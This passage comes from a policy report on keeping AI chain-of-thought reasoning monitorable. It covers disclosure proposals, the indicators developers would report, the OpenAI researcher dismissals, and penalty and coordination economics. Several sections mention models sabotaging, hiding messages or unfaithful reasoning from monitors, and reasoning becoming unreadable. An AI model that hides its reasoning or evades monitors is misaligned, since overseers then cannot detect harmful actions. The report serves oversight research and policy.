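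| *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, November | Frontier developers, each quarter or at each release | Five indicators | Evaluators embedded in the company, or an independent verification organisation |

The Forum recommends that, "all else equal," developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. This is easy to agree with because it doesn't cover the hard cases, where developers want the alternative because it performs better. The Forum comes closer to a real rule when it suggests that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, though it adds that other considerations may override its advice.

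Redwood Research's more demanding proposal would have companies report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. Evaluators wouldn't necessarily see the architectures, but they could interview employees, and employees could tell them if a company's claims were false. A company could state a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth.

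Because depth can miss unreadable communication between agents, Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents exchange information. As an additional or alternative measure, it suggests comparing a new method's gains in silent ability with its gains in overall ability. If silent ability has usually risen by one point for every two points of overall ability, an architecture that adds four points overall should add about two points of silent ability. If it instead adds six points of silent ability, it has probably moved reasoning out of the text.

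Companies would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would convince them that one is acceptable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood would like them to disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff is devoted to the risky designs. Each company would write its own policy and could change it, but would have to publish the changes.

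*Transparency Disclosures* sets out five things for developers to report:

- **Access.** Qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the relevant details of the architecture.
- **Naturalness.** A grader scores how easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness.** A set of tests looks for justifications made up after the fact, text that doesn't reflect the real computation, and hidden messages.
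- **Detection.** The developer reports what share of harmful actions its monitoring misses.
- **Uplift.** The developer reports how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

Uplift is especially useful for judging when readable reasoning is no longer worth keeping. If a monitor catches 60% of sabotage from actions alone and 85% when it also reads the reasoning, it would miss much more sabotage without the reasoning. If it catches 84% from actions alone, a developer could give up the reasoning with little loss on those tests. But low uplift could also mean that the reasoning had already become too poor to help.

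*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fully report uplift and partially report the other four indicators, but their tests and definitions differ so much that outsiders can't easily compare them. The audit doesn't cover Meta, xAI or Chinese developers.

The proposal scores training pressure on the chain of thought 5 out of 5 for how much it would reveal about monitorability, but 1 out of 5 for how well outsiders could verify it. This pressure is therefore not among the five indicators, although it is one of the best-documented causes of hidden reasoning.

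### What companies have said

Disclosure is supposed to make a decline embarrassing and to assure each developer that the others are still keeping their side of the bargain. In the terms of the game, it raises both *x* and *q*. Astra is discouraging on the first point, because OpenAI's disclosure attracted a lot of criticism, including from a US senator, but the company released the model anyway. *Transparency Disclosures* concedes that reputation alone may not be enough.

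Companies' statements about sharing information leave them plenty of discretion. Anthropic has said that it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about an architecture if this was highly relevant to assessing risk, but warned of leaks. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw chains of thought where this is proportionate to a particular purpose. Developers in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, have already let it use internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

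Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan went further in a September essay for the DeepMind Institute, calling for developers to preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation. They also wanted any developer that moves away from the chain of thought to show that its models are still as easy to monitor, which would reverse the burden of proof. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible.

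Official rules seem more developed on reporting than on limits. Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice, developers submit to the EU's AI Office the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025. Regulators can learn from these reports that readable reasoning is declining, but the reports alone don't make developers preserve it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize.

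### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors on the 2025 monitorability paper. According to Balesni, all three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability.

The newsletter Understanding AI compares their accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the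 company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes of opening it.

Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In its full statement, OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company hasn't said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

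Before publishing their accounts, the researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep an open culture, and to preserve monitorability. They wrote that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they shouldn't go ahead with developments that reduce it further. This is much firmer than what Korbak recommended a year earlier. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called a move to latent reasoning probably the most worrying threat, but thought most policies would involve complex trade-offs. He backed only measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions.

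In its statement, OpenAI agrees that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is encouraging but not yet a commitment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would express strong support for the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant it.

The letter's demand is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, even without a new architecture. Taken literally, a ban on developments that reduce monitorability could stop a company from training a better ordinary transformer unless it compensated, for example with longer reasoning. A ban on deep architectures would be easier to accept, but it wouldn't prevent the decline that comes from greater intelligence. Developers who say they support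 monitorability may mean very different promises.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make any agreement harder to verify. Redwood's scheme relies on employees answering evaluators' questions honestly, and employees who fear for their jobs will say less. An agreement also needs people to work out the details with other companies, as Balesni had been doing. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would place little burden on the company and would make its support for outside checks more believable.

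### Stopping a design early

Redwood Research wants companies to report on research prototypes as well as products, partly because abandoning a poor architecture costs less early on. The earlier example of a single developer, in which switching cost $50 million and left a net gain of $15 million, shows how much this can matter. In a variation of that example, the developer first has to run a trial that costs $5 million and has a 40% chance of success.

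Before the trial, the expected net gain is 0.4 × 15 − 5, or $1 million. After a successful trial it is $15 million, and once the developer has also spent the $50 million, it is $65 million. The table shows how large a penalty for deploying the design would make the developer give up at each stage:

| Stage | Expected net gain from continuing | Penalty that would just stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | $1 million | $2.5 million |
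| After a successful trial | $15 million | $15 million |
| After paying to adopt the design | $65 million | $65 million |

A $2.5 million penalty is enough at first because it lowers the possible gain to $12.5 million, and a 40% chance of that is worth $5 million, the same as the cost of the trial. At the last stage, the penalty has to be 26 times as large. By then, staff have also spent months on the design, and competitors may be waiting to exploit any delay.

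Redwood's reports would come after the point when stopping is cheapest, because they cover a prototype only once it is near the frontier, and by then the company will have spent a lot on scaling it up. A published policy could apply earlier. If researchers know which designs the company won't deploy, most will work on something else.

### Secrets, mistakes and outsiders

Developers have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding scrutiny. Competitors can train models on raw chains of thought, and those chains sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Transparency Disclosures* would therefore give only qualified third parties access to them. Redwood acknowledges that the reports it proposes would reveal some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies this. Publishing a single depth figure would reveal far less than publishing the model's full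 design.

Even that figure might reveal too much. If a leading company reports that its best model is ten times as deep as its last one, its competitors learn that a deep design works at full scale, and past design changes suggest that most would follow within 5 to 20 months. A confidential report to an evaluator would avoid this, but competitors would then have to trust the evaluator's word that nobody had left the agreement.

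A fixed rule could also protect the wrong property. Under a simple limit on depth, the harmless rescaling in DeepSeek V4 Pro would count against the model. Future research might also favour a method that conflicts with readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good answers and may require training on the chain of thought. All the main proposals allow exceptions. The Forum's preference lasts only until interpretability catches up, and Redwood, like Shah and Dragan, would accept a new architecture if its developer could show that monitoring still works.

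Monitoring tests need a trained model, but a company can apply a depth limit before training. It would make sense to combine them. Crossing a low depth threshold would trigger testing at small scale, and the company would then need stricter evidence before each increase in size.

Developers who release open weights may not join any agreement. Their architectures are public, so checking them would be easy, but a group of American companies would have no way to penalise them. *Transparency Disclosures* discusses the coordination problem only for US developers. If an outsider adopts a better latent design, each member is in the position of a developer whose rival has already left. In the game, leaving then gains a member 3, compared with 2 when the rival stays, so an agreement that relied on a penalty of 2.5 would collapse.

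Whether members can keep to a voluntary agreement depends on how close the outsider is. Forgoing a 1.7-fold saving in compute, the smaller estimate for the full-bandwidth transformer, would set a developer back about four months, so members could stay ahead with a one-year lead but not with a two-month lead. Regulation could cover more companies than a voluntary agreement, because a government can set the same conditions for every company that sells AI services in its market. It would have much less control over people who download the weights and run the model themselves.
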